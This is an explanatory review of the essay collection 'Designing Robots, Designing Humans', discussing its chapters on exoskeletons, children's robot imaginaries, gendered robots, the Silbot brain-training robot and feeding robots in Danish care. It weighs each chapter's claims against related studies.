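# The Book "Designing Robots, Designing Humans", Edited by Cathrine Hasse and Dorte Marie Søndergaard

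## The book and its argument

*Designing Robots, Designing Humans* is a collection of essays about how people and robots shape one another. Its editors, the anthropologist Cathrine Hasse and the social psychologist Dorte Marie Søndergaard, are professors at Aarhus University in Denmark. The book has an introduction and eight chapters in about 150 pages, and its contributors draw on psychology, anthropology and philosophy. Routledge published the hardback on 7 August 2019. The British Library dates it to 2018, based on data from before printing, and one bookseller lists it as 2020.

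The chapters, with their authors and their machines:

1. Jennifer Robertson: robotic exoskeletons (powered frames that people wear on the body) in Japan
2. Dorte Marie Søndergaard: humanoid robots and avatars
3. Pat Treusch: robots in a kitchen laboratory
4. Raffaele Rodogno and Marco Nørskov: self-driving cars
5. Niels Christian Mossfeldt Nickelsen: robots that help people eat
6. Cathrine Hasse: the robots that children imagine and draw
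7. Lasse Blond and Finn Olesen: Silbot, a South Korean robot in Danish elderly care
8. Amanda Sharkey, Natalie Wood and Raihah Aminuddin: robot companions for children and older people, such as the seal-shaped Paro

Søndergaard and Hasse wrote the introduction together, and the chapter on children's robots is the only one Hasse wrote alone. Claims in the other chapters belong to their respective authors. The book's visible reception is limited to a few citations in later research, at least one of them by a contributor.

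According to the publisher's description, *Designing Robots, Designing Humans* examines how people and robots interact now, whereas most research concentrates on the imagined future of robotics. Researchers can observe present interactions directly, for example by watching a care home resident try to eat with a robot arm, but they can't yet check a forecast about the household of 2050. However, findings about current robots become dated as the technology changes.

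The distinction between present and future is also less clear than it sounds. Children's drawings of robots are evidence of an *imaginary*, a shared picture of what a technology is and what future it will bring. People hold such pictures in the present, whether or not that future arrives. Hasse had been studying the difference between these pictures and real robots for some time. Hasse (2017), in *Innovation i kulturøkologier* ("Innovation in cultural ecologies"), observed that the humanoids of film and television are very different from the commercial robots that firms aim at social work and welfare services, and that few people pay attention to how social robots work in practice.

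The international standard that Hasse's research group took as its starting point defines a *robot* as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks with some autonomy. Autonomy here means acting on its current state and sensor readings without human intervention. A *social robot* interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression, and is *socially assistive* if it is meant to help with care, training or teaching. Scandinavians use the term *welfare technology* for devices meant both to support older, ill or disabled people and to save public money. *Ethnography* is research based on long observation of people in their ordinary setting, usually with interviews.

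### Two directions of design

The title refers both to how designers build assumptions about people into robots and to how robots in use change what people do and how they see themselves. *Show me your office*, a profile in Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus, describes Hasse's interest in the second of these: how sharing a society with artificial beings affects creative beings like humans.

An *inscription* is an assumption about users and their behaviour that has become part of a device. For example, a small table-top robot that reminds older people to drink water might turn its head every two hours, ask its owner to lift a glass in front of the camera, and then praise them. Its designers would be assuming that the owner is at home all day, hears well, has steady hands and forgets to drink. They would also be assuming that more water is better, which is wrong for someone whose doctor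 has told them to limit fluids.

A year with the robot in the kitchen could change its owner's life in ways no designer intended. The owner might plan walks around the even hours, and on some days lift an empty glass to keep the robot quiet. A daughter who used to call in the afternoon to ask about such things might call less often because the robot is handling them. The owner, who once assumed that people simply notice when they are thirsty, might start to say that they can't be trusted to.

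The example runs together three claims of rising strength. The division is an expository one and does not come from the editors:

1. Every design presupposes some user.
2. That presupposition changes what users do.
3. It changes what people take a human being to be.

A reader can accept that designers presuppose a certain user and still reject the later claims. The claims also require different evidence. Researchers can visit a laboratory to learn what kind of owner designers imagine, such as one with steady hands. They have to observe people's daily lives to show that the robot changed them. To show that it changed the owner's idea of a person, they would need to know what that idea was beforehand, and few studies of robots begin early enough to find out.

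### What robot makers assume

Every design is made with some user in mind, as a chair is made for someone whose knees bend. The more interesting questions are which user the makers imagine, where they got that picture, and how hard it is to correct.

The idea is older than social robots. *Of robots and humans* (Fischer, Östlund and Peine, 2020) traces it to two scholars of science and technology writing in the early 1990s. Steve Woolgar observed a company's usability trials of a microcomputer and found that the company arranged them so that users would behave "correctly", as the designers expected. Madeleine Akrich compared a device to a film script, which assigns roles to the people and machines in a scene. She added that users can refuse or rewrite their roles.

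Hasse led the largest study of robot makers' assumptions, REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics). Aarhus coordinated the EU-funded project, which ran for three years from January 2017 and had partners in Italy, Britain and Germany. *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, quotes Hasse on the project's starting question, which was how far robot makers take account of end users and of people who are affected by robots but aren't their intended users. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the team studied 11 types of robot in 13 European countries and conducted 160 interviews.

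Hasse (2019), in *The multi-variation approach*, explains how the researchers studied a case, using a bricklaying robot as an example because confidentiality agreements cover the real ones. The researchers began with one robot and its main project manager. They then made up to six or seven visits to partner firms that supplied parts such as the mobile base or the guidance system. They often interviewed the intended users, here local bricklayers. Then they looked for people outside the project whom the robot would also affect, such as teachers of construction workers, trade unions, and bricklayers in countries with different working practices. A case could include 12 to 25 people. Finally, the team coded all the interviews and searched for patterns that recurred across otherwise dissimilar robots. Hasse reasons that a pattern found across such varied cases is unlikely to be peculiar to one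 laboratory.

Several patterns recurred. Robot makers took a typical male hand as the standard for operators of a bricklaying system. They regarded a robot as universal when it suited only sites close to the environment it was designed in, so they missed differences in physical surroundings, or between northern and southern Europe in healthcare and labour policy. They also presented unfinished robots as finished. Public videos showed machines working side by side with people, but the fieldworkers found that the same machines were far from doing this smoothly. This habit concerns the robot more than the user, but it contributes to the imaginary. Roboticists speak of a "Hollywood effect", in which people expect real robots to perform like the ones in films, and Hasse suspects that the makers' publicity strengthens it.

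The hand and the falsely universal robot are good examples of inscription, since women and southern hospitals could be excluded without anyone deciding to exclude them. But Hasse doesn't count the cases in which either turned up, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking. The argument from the variety of robots also has a gap, because one project with one guiding question studied all of them, and researchers who set out to find overlooked people will tend to find some. Hasse grants that the patterns might change with more variations or fewer, and that the method gives up the long stays of traditional anthropology. For comparison, *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics* (Sorenson, 2019) reports on five months among the engineers of a single Danish industrial robotics project. REELER makes it credible that the mismatch between imagined and actual users is widespread, but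 doesn't establish how often it occurs or how much harm it does.

The project proposed a new profession of "alignment experts", trained in social science and economics as well as technology, who would bring affected people's concerns into a robot's development early. The researchers may be biased towards this conclusion because they are social scientists themselves, but their hospital findings are concrete. An exoskeleton can help a patient with a spinal injury to walk, but a nurse may first have to strap the patient into it. In the CORDIS article, Hasse says that designers tended to overlook how robots affect nurses' everyday work. REELER also tried out "mini-publics", in which nurses or factory workers talk directly to developers and decision-makers, and role-play, in which roboticists act as, for instance, an elderly person in a care home.

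Other research gives reason to doubt that contact with users is enough. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Louis Neven of a companion robot for older people, in which ageist stereotypes influenced the design more than did the information designers obtained from test users. Fischer's own fieldwork suggests why this can happen. Over six months, Fischer made 19 visits to two robot laboratories at a European institute of technology. One group was developing a talking robot head expressly for older users, while the other worked on general-purpose robots and had no explicit concern with users. Engineers in both groups formed pictures of users through their ordinary work. If that is right, engineers who meet real users still return to the work that produced the imaginary ones. The evidence is limited, since Fischer studied only two laboratories and visited the robot-head group only five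 times, always for meetings. Even so, the result casts doubt on REELER's hope that closer collaboration will close the gap.

REELER and the book share people and themes, but their findings are separate. For example, CORDIS's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics* lists a 2017 paper on feeding robots that Nickelsen wrote for the project's working-paper series. The book also has a chapter on feeding robots, which has to be judged on the evidence it presents.

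### From conduct to self-image

The example of the nurse with the straps shows an effect outside the laboratory, where a device designed for a patient changed the nurse's working day. This is the least controversial form of the claim that built-in assumptions alter conduct. If a robot needs a helper whom its designers forgot, somebody will have to take on that role.

It is harder to show that robots steer people as their designers intended. In *Studying robots outside the lab* (2019), Blond draws on two years of ethnography around a South Korean socially assistive robot in Danish elderly care, and argues that roboticists cannot control how people use what they build. Users and their surroundings do much to make the robot social, which fits Akrich's point about rewritten scripts. Hasse calls these surroundings a *cultural ecology*, a local setting in which people, things and routines must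 adapt to one another when a new technology arrives. On this view the designer's assumptions are one influence among several, as when the owner of the water robot learned to lift an empty glass.

*Posthumanist* theories treat humans as formed together with their technologies and surroundings, so there is no separate, fixed human being for a robot to resemble or replace. On this view, new machines may change what humans are. A *transhumanist*, despite the similar name, hopes or expects that technology will enhance or surpass biological humans. Someone who believes in a fixed human nature can accept that robots change people's beliefs about humans but deny that they change human nature itself. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse, but evidence that beliefs have changed is not enough to show that humans have.

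In *Mennesketeknologi* ("Human technology"), Hasse (2020) contrasts posthumanist anthropology with the views of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Hasse, both believe that bodies do not matter to being human, so humanity and intelligence can be transferred to machines. Ishiguro, who builds lifelike androids to find out what people are, says that 80 to 90 percent of human life depends on technology and concludes that the distinction between humans and robots is nonsense. In the documentary *Robolove*, he says that the more experiments his laboratory does, the more its researchers realise that humans are machines too.

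Hasse bases her reply on some 15 years of fieldwork by her research group and visits to more than 20 robot laboratories. The anthropologist Tim Ingold learned to see reindeer as social beings by living among the Sami, who see them that way. Hasse argues that an anthropologist who lived among engineers would not learn to see robots as social beings, because in daily work engineers treat their creations as machines, whether they look like a woman or a box on wheels. In 2019 Hasse visited Ishiguro's laboratory in Osaka and operated his android double from behind a screen. The android, which she calls a wax-doll telephone, spoke her words in a metallic male voice, and she reports that she could convince people in the next room that it was autonomous.

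This is a good argument against taking the films at face value, but a weaker one against Ishiguro's philosophy. Hasse observed how engineers regard robots, whereas Ishiguro's remark is about how his experiments led him to regard *people*. An engineer can treat robots as mere machines and still believe that humans are machines too. If anything, Ishiguro's remark is slight evidence that making robots changes what someone thinks a human being is, although he may have held the view before he built any.

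Hasse regards being intensely social and collective as central to humans, and the robots in the films do not reflect this because they appear as self-sufficient individuals. She ends the essay worrying that, if humans are as changeable as anthropology has found them to be, they might be on their way to becoming as solitary as those robots. Her fieldwork does not test this.

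## The people robots are modelled on: children's drawings, intact bodies and gender

Hasse's chapter in *Designing Robots, Designing Humans*, "Material concept formation: inequality in children's conceptual robot imaginaries", is about children, who often have ideas about robots before they meet one. Some listings begin the title with "Drawing the posthuman future?" instead. The chapter is connected with a 2015 project, The Robot is Present. Hasse (2022) notes in *Humanism, Posthumanism, and New Humanism* that the project involved Danish schools and a museum in the town of Skive.

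Marina Abramović's performance *The Artist Is Present* inspired the museum's installation. Researchers interviewed children about the sounds, looks and voice of NAO, a small programmable humanoid. They also asked children to draw a robot in action, before or after the exhibition. The researchers and the museum collected more than 100 drawings, according to *HRI research activities*, Aarhus University's page on its human-robot interaction work.

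### What the children drew

In *Language and Robots*, Hasse (2022) describes drawing sessions that her group held with Danish schoolchildren in 2015 and 2016. She takes the account from her book *Posthumanist Learning* (2020), so its details may not appear in the chapter.

The researchers asked the children to draw one or more robots doing something, perhaps together with others, and gave them the same kind of pens and paper at every school. Most children drew lifelike companions that could talk, dance and watch films, as the children did, and they borrowed from *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*. One group drew robots that looked much more like machines. The researchers learned in interviews that all the children in this group had built robots at a special school event or had some similar connection, such as a brother who built them.

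Hasse explains the difference with the work of the learning theorist Lev Vygotsky. In his view, words are linked to thoughts indirectly, through meanings that people form together and keep revising, and people perceive and think with the resulting concepts. Hasse adds that handling physical things also revises these meanings. A child who has only watched *Wall-E* and a child who has spent an afternoon attaching a motor to plastic bricks both say "robot", but they have different concepts of it. This is presumably what "material concept formation" refers to. Hasse had made a similar point about adults in 2017, arguing that only human concept formation puts the android in the film *Ex Machina*, which murders its maker and leaves wearing a dress, under the same word as a clumsy penguin-shaped machine in a Danish rehabilitation centre.

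Hasse also uses children's ideas of robots as evidence about people. In *Humanism, Posthumanism, and New Humanism* she calls robots an "inverted mirror" that shows the limits of what we accept as human-like. On this reading, a child who draws a robot watching a film sees watching films as something a companion does. That is plausible, but a child might also draw a dancing robot because dancing is fun to draw.

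The wording of the task may explain some of the companions, since children asked to draw a robot doing something with others will tend to draw a sociable one. It can't explain the difference between builders and non-builders, because both were given the same task. However, Hasse's group noticed the builders only when looking through the finished drawings, and *Language and Robots* doesn't report how many there were. Children who build robots may also have already been more interested in machinery. The museum drawings have a different problem, because a child who had just met NAO could simply have drawn it.

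### Who gets to build a robot

The difference Hasse describes in *Language and Robots* would be an inequality if some children had more chances to build robots than others, and if the machine-like concept served those children better. This is a reconstruction from her related work. She doesn't speak of inequality there, and the chapter may define it differently.

Some evidence for unequal chances comes from *Robotter i Folkeskolen* ("Robots in the Danish public school") by Esbensen, Hasse and colleagues (2016). The study surveyed 272 schools about robots in teaching, and 239 answered that they used them, had used them or were considering it. It then examined nine schools more closely, with 30 interviews and 13 classroom observations. Students did most of this fieldwork, and the researchers call it a mini-project whose conclusions need caution.

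Nearly everyone was interested in the robots, but their use depended heavily on a few enthusiasts. One teacher reported being the main user of the school's NAO and meeting resistance from some colleagues. At another school, a former head had bought a NAO largely for prestige, and it stood mostly unused. The robots were also expensive, and one head recalled having to find 100,000 kroner for the first. A pupil's experience of robots therefore depended on the school and the teacher.

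The type of robot may also matter. Pupils build LEGO Mindstorms robots from parts, then program them, whereas NAO arrives complete, with a face and limbs. If Hasse is right that building robots changes pupils' concept of them, lessons with NAO might change it less, even at a school that has spent far more money. None of these studies compared the two.

Several teachers hoped that robots would help pupils who struggle with books. Two of them called these pupils "doers", and also described children who played on computers at home and arrived with a huge technical vocabulary, including first-graders who could program better than their teacher. One of the two added that weaker pupils fell behind just as often in robot lessons. This thin evidence suggests that such lessons could widen the gap they are supposed to narrow. Citing the study in 2017, Hasse wrote that children in the early grades already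 have ideas about robots from popular culture. If nearly every child starts with an idea of robots from films, contact with real robots is a likely source of later differences.

### Does experience change the picture?

The best recent test of Hasse's explanation is *Moving Beyond Stereotypes* (Bakala, Pires and colleagues, 2025), which followed 30 children aged five and six at a public kindergarten in Montevideo, Uruguay. The children took part in 15 sessions with educational robots over five months in 2022, and drew and described an imagined robot before the first session and after the last. At the start, they gave their robots human appearance and abilities, as children had in earlier research. Afterwards, they were less likely to make their robots human-like or give them a gender, and most imagined robots under their own control.

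This is stronger evidence than the Danish drawings, because the researchers followed the same children through the change. But there was no control group. Bakala and colleagues argue that they didn't need one because children had drawn much the same human-like robots in studies over more than 20 years, in several countries and age groups. Those studies show what children without much robot experience tend to draw, but not what a particular five-year-old would draw five months later, with better motor skills, for adults who had spent those months bringing small programmable machines to class. Some children may have kept their old idea of a robot and just learned what these adults meant by the word. The researchers also had to exclude a third classroom because its teacher had strongly influenced the second round of drawings, so the adults present can evidently have a large effect on what children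 draw.

Other studies that Bakala and colleagues review suggest that different kinds of experience with robots may have different effects. In a small study by Mioduser and colleagues, six kindergarten children gave more psychological explanations of a robot as its tasks became more complex, but moved back towards technical ones when they programmed it. Williams and colleagues had children aged four to six program a robot for about an hour to learn simple ideas from artificial intelligence. Those who learned more were more likely to think that robots were closer to people than to toys. Kahn and colleagues found that children aged 9 to 15 granted a robot some moral standing after only 15 minutes with it. Watching or talking to a robot seems to encourage children to see it as human-like, while building and programming usually weaken that view, though not in the Williams study.

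It is also debatable whether the machine-like picture is better for children. Bakala and colleagues want children to engage with technology critically, which is harder for a child who believes a robot acts on its own wishes and that nobody controls it. Malinverni and colleagues, whom they cite, are less negative about human-like robots, which they see as one way children make sense of a machine's nature and purpose. They think this could help children use robots as avatars to communicate with others. A child could presumably learn how a motor works and still enjoy naming the robot.

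A larger Italian study, *Imagining the Artificial* (2026), shows how varied children's ideas are. Researchers at the University of Bergamo report on 761 pupils aged 6 to 13 who answered the question "What is a robot for you?" at the start of science and technology projects in 2024/25. The pupils answered in short texts, drawings or both, with 145 drawings in total. In the random sample of 200 responses used for percentages so far, 42 percent concerned what a robot does, mostly in general terms, and 39 percent what it is. Software and artificial intelligence came up in 16 percent, and physical components in 11 percent. Some pupils wrote about help, care and play, or about robots as friends and as risks.

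The Italian pupils were asked "What is a robot?", which can be answered with a definition, whereas Hasse's group asked for a scene with a robot in it. This difference may explain why actions and components are so prominent in the Italian answers and companions in the Danish drawings. The two collections therefore can't show whether children's ideas changed in the decade between them.

Neither newer study measures inequality. All the children in Montevideo received the sessions, and the Bergamo researchers sorted answers by theme rather than by the pupils' background. The Uruguayan results make it more credible that hands-on experience changes children's concepts. To support an argument about inequality, researchers would also have to compare children who have robots, building kits or technically minded relatives at home with classmates who don't.

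### The body an exoskeleton expects

An exoskeleton follows the human form even more closely than a humanoid does, because a person has to wear it. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson opens the book with "Gotai: corporeal aesthetics and robotic exoskeletons in Japan". *Gotai* literally means "five body parts" and refers to the intact body, with its head and limbs. The word "aesthetics" in the title indicates that the ideal concerns how a body should look as well as what it can do.

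Robertson criticises an attitude she calls *cyborg able-ism*. Able-ism treats the non-disabled body as the standard and other bodies as falling short of it, and a cyborg combines organism and machine. A society with this attitude values disabled people more when technology lets them stand and move like everyone else.

The devices' mechanics partly support this criticism. Unlike a prosthesis, which replaces a missing limb, an exoskeleton moves a limb that is already there. A typical powered leg frame attaches to the hips, thighs and lower legs, so it is no use to someone without legs and little use to someone whose joints no longer bend far enough. Many models also require the wearer to balance on crutches, which takes strong arms and working hands. The frame best suits a person whose body is outwardly whole but doesn't move as it used to, and this user is inscribed in its physical design.

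But a device can exclude some bodies without its makers idealising others. A walking frame has to push against something, just as glasses don't help people who have no sight. Better evidence of able-ism would be a government that paid for walking machines while leaving stations without lifts, or publicity that presented standing up as ending disability.

Wearers' own reasons for using an exoskeleton also matter. Someone with a spinal injury might want to stand for exercise, or to talk to friends at eye level, then use a wheelchair to go shopping. That person can find the exoskeleton useful without accepting that walking is the only proper way to get about. Robertson's criticism has more force where people feel they must wear one to be taken seriously. REELER's hospital findings don't show which situation is more common, because they concern the work exoskeletons create for nurses.

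### A kitchen built for a robot

Pat Treusch's chapter, "Performing the kitchen", is about a laboratory version of the home. Treusch studied Armar, a humanoid robot that engineers in Karlsruhe, Germany, developed to help with kitchen tasks.

Engineers who test robots in a laboratory kitchen have to turn housework into tasks that a robot can attempt and they can check. Fetching a cup is a good task because they can easily see whether the robot has brought it. It is much harder to test whether a robot notices that the milk is running out or remembers that a guest can't eat nuts. If engineers leave such things out, housework becomes a list of movements, with a user who makes requests and a helper who carries them out. In an ordinary home, the same person often does the noticing, deciding and carrying, and that person has usually been a woman. A robot could take over the carrying and still leave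 her to do the noticing and deciding.

Treusch's subtitle refers to "enactments of subject–object relations". In this kind of research, enacting a relation means producing it through one's actions. When Armar hands a visitor a cup, the people in the room may treat it as a subject that acts as an assistant. If it freezes and an engineer restarts it, it is an object again. This fits Hasse's observation that engineers treat their robots as machines in daily work, since the same engineers may present a robot quite differently to visitors.

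The subtitle also describes Treusch as becoming a "queering witness". The phrase recalls the "modest witness", the name historians of science gave to the gentleman observer of early experiments, whose apparent neutrality made his reports credible. The feminist scholar Donna Haraway later used the name to criticise that neutrality. A queering witness, on the most natural reading, admits to being part of the scene and unsettles the categories it depends on, such as helper and tool, or masculine and feminine. This approach can expose assumptions that the engineers no longer notice. But like REELER's search for overlooked people, it is prone to confirmation bias, and a study of one laboratory can't show how widespread the assumptions are.

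### Giving robots a gender

Søndergaard's chapter is titled "On humanoids, avatars and the rest of us: gender and designing our new Others". An avatar represents a person in a virtual world. In social theory, an "Other" is someone against whom people define themselves, so a designer who gives a machine a woman's voice and a servant's job may also affect what people expect of women. This would be an example of the strongest of the three claims about design, that robots change what people think a human being is.

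In a 2010 article on what she called "robo-sexism" in Japan, Robertson had made the related argument that roboticists assign gender to humanoids according to commonplace assumptions about men's and women's roles. Such assumptions also appear outside laboratories. Bakala and colleagues describe a study in which Blancas and colleagues asked children aged nine and ten to design robots. Boys most often drew military, police and other "defense" robots, and no girl drew one. Girls' robots had a wider range of functions, most often in health and learning. The children had seen three real robots beforehand, two of them human-like, and over 70 percent of their designs were human-like too.

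That last result illustrates a problem that Palmitesta and colleagues (2024) raise in *Design a robot that is able to…*. Studies of gender stereotypes usually ask people to judge existing robots, which manufacturers may already have made to look male or female. The answers could then reflect the manufacturer's stereotypes as much as the respondent's. Palmitesta and colleagues instead asked children to draw a robot that could perform either a stereotypically female or a stereotypically male task. This avoids the influence of a manufacturer's design on the experiment, though robots the children have seen on television may still influence their drawings. Because the tasks are themselves stereotyped, the method is better suited to testing whether children connect jobs with gender than whether they would think of gender unprompted.

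The Montevideo children were free to imagine any robot, and they assigned gender less often after five months of sessions. This suggests that, for young children at least, gender is part of imagining a robot as human-like and fades as that image does. Designers may therefore find it easier to avoid gender with plain, machine-like robots than with humanoids. But Bakala and colleagues recorded only what the children thought about robots. To test whether gendered machines affect how people see one another, as Søndergaard's title implies, researchers would also have to ask what people think about women and men.

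## Two robots in Danish care: a Korean brain trainer and a feeding arm

Two chapters of the book are about robots that people in Danish care had to live and work with: Silbot, which leads brain-training games for older people, and robotic arms that help disabled people eat.

### From English teacher to brain trainer

Silbot began as Engkey, a remotely operated robot that taught English in South Korean primary schools. Its makers at the Korean institute KIST reprogrammed it to lead memory and reasoning games for older people, hoping to prevent or slow dementia. According to Blond, they presented this new use to Danish and Finnish health officials separately, and both Aarhus and Helsinki tested the robot between autumn 2011 and early 2012.

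The version of Silbot that arrived was an egg-shaped machine on three wheels, about as tall as a six-year-old, with a cartoon face and flippers like a penguin's. In a 90-minute session, players sat at small tables with touchscreen tablets while Silbot moved around a chequered floor, explained the rules and hurried them along. In one game they memorised the robot's route across the squares and then walked it themselves. A second robot, a talking head called Mero, stood on a podium behind. Only 8 of the 16 games worked when the robots reached Aarhus.

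At the Danish rehabilitation centre Hasse describes, 32 people trained with Silbot in groups of eight. Its remarks often had little to do with their answers, and it could repeat the same remark four or five times. Some participants told it to shut up. When it stopped in front of others, blinking and smiling, they blushed and asked it why it was looking at them like that. Hasse thinks people will try very hard to make contact with a machine, even when they know it is one.

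Silbot's Danish was a word-for-word translation from Korean. The robot scolded slow players, and a wrong answer set off loud boos. The staff wanted it to praise people instead of asking whether they couldn't do better. Hasse writes that the staff reprogrammed it, but Blond reports that the Korean developers insisted on making all changes themselves. Perhaps the staff chose the words and the developers entered them. The changes took so long that one employee partly blamed them for the project's slow progress. Some of the old tone survived. Blond heard a later version tell players to buck up because time was running out, and the instructor suggested that Silbot might be tired of playing the same games.

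The robot also changed the working day. One employee came in earlier and earlier to prepare the session, test the system and make coffee, and she doubted that the project would have had the same results otherwise. In the sessions Blond watched, instructors repeated whatever players couldn't make out in the robot's synthetic voice. Some time limits were far too short, such as ten seconds for a 16-piece puzzle, and one instructor let players carry on. The first Danish instructor told Blond, "You will gain nothing from just turning on the robot," and she explained the games on a blackboard before it started.

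This is good evidence that a robot can change what people do, though the staff's routines changed most. It doesn't show whether Silbot helped the participants, since neither Hasse nor Blond tested whether the training slows dementia. If it does, the games or the company of seven other people might help more than the robot.

### What counts as cultural baggage

Blond and Olesen's chapter, "Unpacking the cultural baggage of travelling robots", also deals with the Finnish trial. *Cultural baggage* presumably means the assumptions a robot brings from the place where it was made, which users elsewhere have to accept, work around or remove. Such baggage is a kind of inscription that becomes visible when the robot moves to a new place.

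Blond's two-year ethnography, published separately, contains some good candidates, including the boos and a game in which players caught animated moneybags on a screen. The developers had designed the game around the average height of Koreans, so the motion sensor missed some of the taller Danes' movements. The game example is about bodies more than culture, but here too a setting that nobody noticed in Korea became a fault in Denmark.

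One employee in Hasse's article explained the scolding by saying that in Korea there is a winner and a loser. Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, give reasons to be wary of such explanations. They argue that most roboticists equate culture with nationality, which leaves out immigrants, subcultures and anyone who doesn't behave as their compatriots are supposed to. Scholars in other fields have proposed hundreds of definitions of culture. Some treat it as a pattern of behaviour that a group hands down, others as something that people keep producing together.

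Mansouri and Taylor conclude that no single definition of "culture" suits all of robotics, and compare the term with "hardness" in materials science. Engineers can measure a metal's hardness by how shallow a dent a known force leaves in it. But rubber springs back, so the same test would rank it as harder than metal, and engineers need another definition for it. Likewise, a robot that gives directions in a shopping mall might need only a rough national pattern, but one that works beside the same people for years needs a concept of culture that allows for change on both sides.

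The Silbot story contains both concepts of culture. The remark about winners and losers treats culture as a national pattern, while Hasse's cultural ecology treats it as a process of mutual adaptation. Her account holds up fairly well against the objection because it rests on particular events, such as the rewritten lines and the early mornings.

The national explanation is much weaker. Silbot's manners might have come from a Korean style of teaching, but they might equally have come from its first use with schoolchildren, the quiz format, or the literal translation, which can make a polite sentence sound rude. To decide between these, researchers would need to know how older Koreans reacted to the original lines, which neither Hasse nor Blond reports. If they also disliked the boos, the baggage came from the designers rather than from Korean culture. Mansouri and Taylor want roboticists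 to keep the concept of culture despite its many meanings. "Cultural baggage" can also remain useful if whoever uses the term explains where each part of it came from.

### Why buy such a robot?

Hasse argues that Danish public institutions buy social robots mainly as *culture markers*, signs that they are ready for innovation, and not because staff or patients need them. Universities, companies and governments develop the machines together because it is technically possible. The staff then do the largely unrecognised work of making them useful.

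In her account, a cultural ecology either absorbs a new arrival or expels it. The centre stopped using Mero, whose neck couldn't support its heavy head. Silbot disrupted the daily routine but stayed, because managers saw it as innovative and the staff adapted to include it.

Hasse documents the staff's work well, but not the buyers' motive. She quotes a municipal manager of technology purchases, who complained that Korean and Japanese developers make a device because they can and rarely look at practical needs first. This complaint is evidence about the developers, not the buyers. Hasse reports that the municipality expected a robot that could give brain training to older people and others in rehabilitation, which sounds like a need, even if the robot met it badly.

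The project may also have had a commercial motive. Blond reports that Aarhus bought three Silbots and later the copyright to the robot and its games, and that the project's members repeatedly discussed selling the robot in Denmark and the rest of Europe. This had not happened, because a municipality can't lawfully sell products and no company would sign a contract to sell it.

The Finnish project team in Helsinki tried the same robots in the same period and judged them unnecessary, underdeveloped and too expensive. If public bodies buy such robots mainly as signs of innovation, it is unclear why Aarhus found them worth the money and Helsinki didn't. Hasse can use the idea of a cultural ecology to describe both outcomes afterwards, but she doesn't say which workplace features would have predicted them.

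Aarhus eventually got a robot it could use. In 2012 the developers responded to Danish complaints by replacing the egg with Silbot-3, a slimmer model with jointed arms and a woman's face on a screen. Even so, Blond found that more than five years passed before its use became routine. In an earlier model of robot adoption, based on vacuum cleaners in private homes, routines form within two to six months. A household can presumably get used to a vacuum cleaner without rewriting scripts or training new operators.

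His account and Hasse's aren't fully independent, since Hasse and Olesen supervised his research. He did his formal interviews in 2016 and 2017, so his account of the first trials depends on old documents and people's memories. But he saw later problems himself, including when Silbot-3 left its floor and crashed into the table in front of him.

### A robot arm at the dinner table

Nickelsen's chapter is called "'Active citizenship' and feeding assistive robotics: a crumbling story?" *Active citizenship* is the policy ideal that people who receive public care should look after themselves as far as possible and take part in society. A machine that lets someone eat without help seems perfectly suited to this goal. Nickelsen finds one obvious success, but otherwise the devices, which were supposed to fit neatly into users' lives, had several unintended consequences, so he calls their introduction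 a crumbling story.

His earlier research shows how the same kind of machine can succeed with one person and fail with another, though the chapter may cover different cases. In *Criteria of implementing feeding assistance robots in disability care*, Nickelsen (2013) reports on a government pilot project with 30 physically disabled people in three municipalities. He followed four of them for ten months at one institution, along with their robots and four care assistants. The residents all agreed to let him watch three meals, but the assistants and the local project manager refused further observation. Instead, the assistants kept logbooks, took photographs and discussed them with him in three group meetings. Three of the four residents couldn't speak, so the study mostly records the assistants' views. Nickelsen doesn't name the model of robot.

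Tina, aged 25, has cerebral palsy and little strength in her arms. She controlled the feeding robot with two buttons strapped to her thighs, one to raise and lower the spoon and the other to turn the plate. She took the robot to her parents' home at weekends and told the assistants when they were doing something wrong. While she ate, an assistant could do her accounts. Before the robot was introduced, an assistant often had to feed two residents at once, which the staff thought disgraceful.

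Annika, aged 45, could press only one button, placed behind her right ear. She didn't understand when to press it, and she accidentally started the spoon whenever she turned her head to look at someone. An assistant had to sit beside her throughout the meal to turn the plate and rescue the food. She lost seven or eight kilos between May and September, when the project finally let her stop using the arm. The assistants had thought her meals undignified from the start, but others took notice only when the assistants could point to her weight chart.

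The arm is for people who can't lift a fork, but its inscribed user must still be able to press the right button at the right moment, sit in the right position and keep their attention on the plate. Tina matched this user, but Annika didn't, partly because she was very interested in everything that went on in the dining room. Given that interest, it would be odd to call either of them more "active" than the other.

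Three of the four residents whom Nickelsen followed lost weight. The assistants wondered whether this was only because food fell off the spoon, or also because residents ate less when they missed having someone with them. Some residents had begun to ask for company at other times, such as at bedtime. The staff did not get to keep the time they saved. They reported that the institution soon took in residents who needed more care.

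### The official figures

The official evaluation was far more favourable. Robohub's *Eating robots improve quality of life and save resources* (2012) summarises the Danish Technological Institute's results from 36 users of two machines, the Neater Eater Manual and the Neater Eater Electric. The institute estimated that a machine saved 16 minutes and 44 seconds of staff time per meal. The manual model would typically pay for itself in 95 days and the electric one in 206, and national use would save 317 working years annually. The institute also reported gains in independence and quality of life, but Robohub's summary doesn't mention users' weight.

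This appears to be the project that Nickelsen studied, because the managers and the evaluator are the same, although he counts 30 participants. If so, Tina's push-button arm was presumably the electric model. Neither evaluation was fully independent. The institute was a partner in the project, and the fund that paid for it required documented staff savings. The social ministry had asked Nickelsen to evaluate one municipality, and he reports that the ministry had strong reservations about his plan to present the weight loss at a conference.

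The two evaluations can still both be right about the meals they describe, since an average saving of nearly 17 minutes is compatible with a large saving for Tina and almost none for Annika. The national figure is more doubtful because it depends on how many people resemble Tina. By a rough calculation, saving 317 working years would require 1,700 to 2,000 people to eat three meals a day with a machine.

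Danish municipalities went on to look for such people. *The entwinement of policy, design and care scripts* (Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard, 2022) describes how feeding robots became one of four welfare technologies in a national rollout from 2014 to 2018. The municipalities' association declared that the planned savings had been achieved, but this covered all four technologies. Each municipality had bought many feeding robots but struggled to find enough suitable users, so the association ended its policy of spreading the robots. This is strong evidence against the projection, even if the robots helped the people they suited.

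### Choosing whom to eat with

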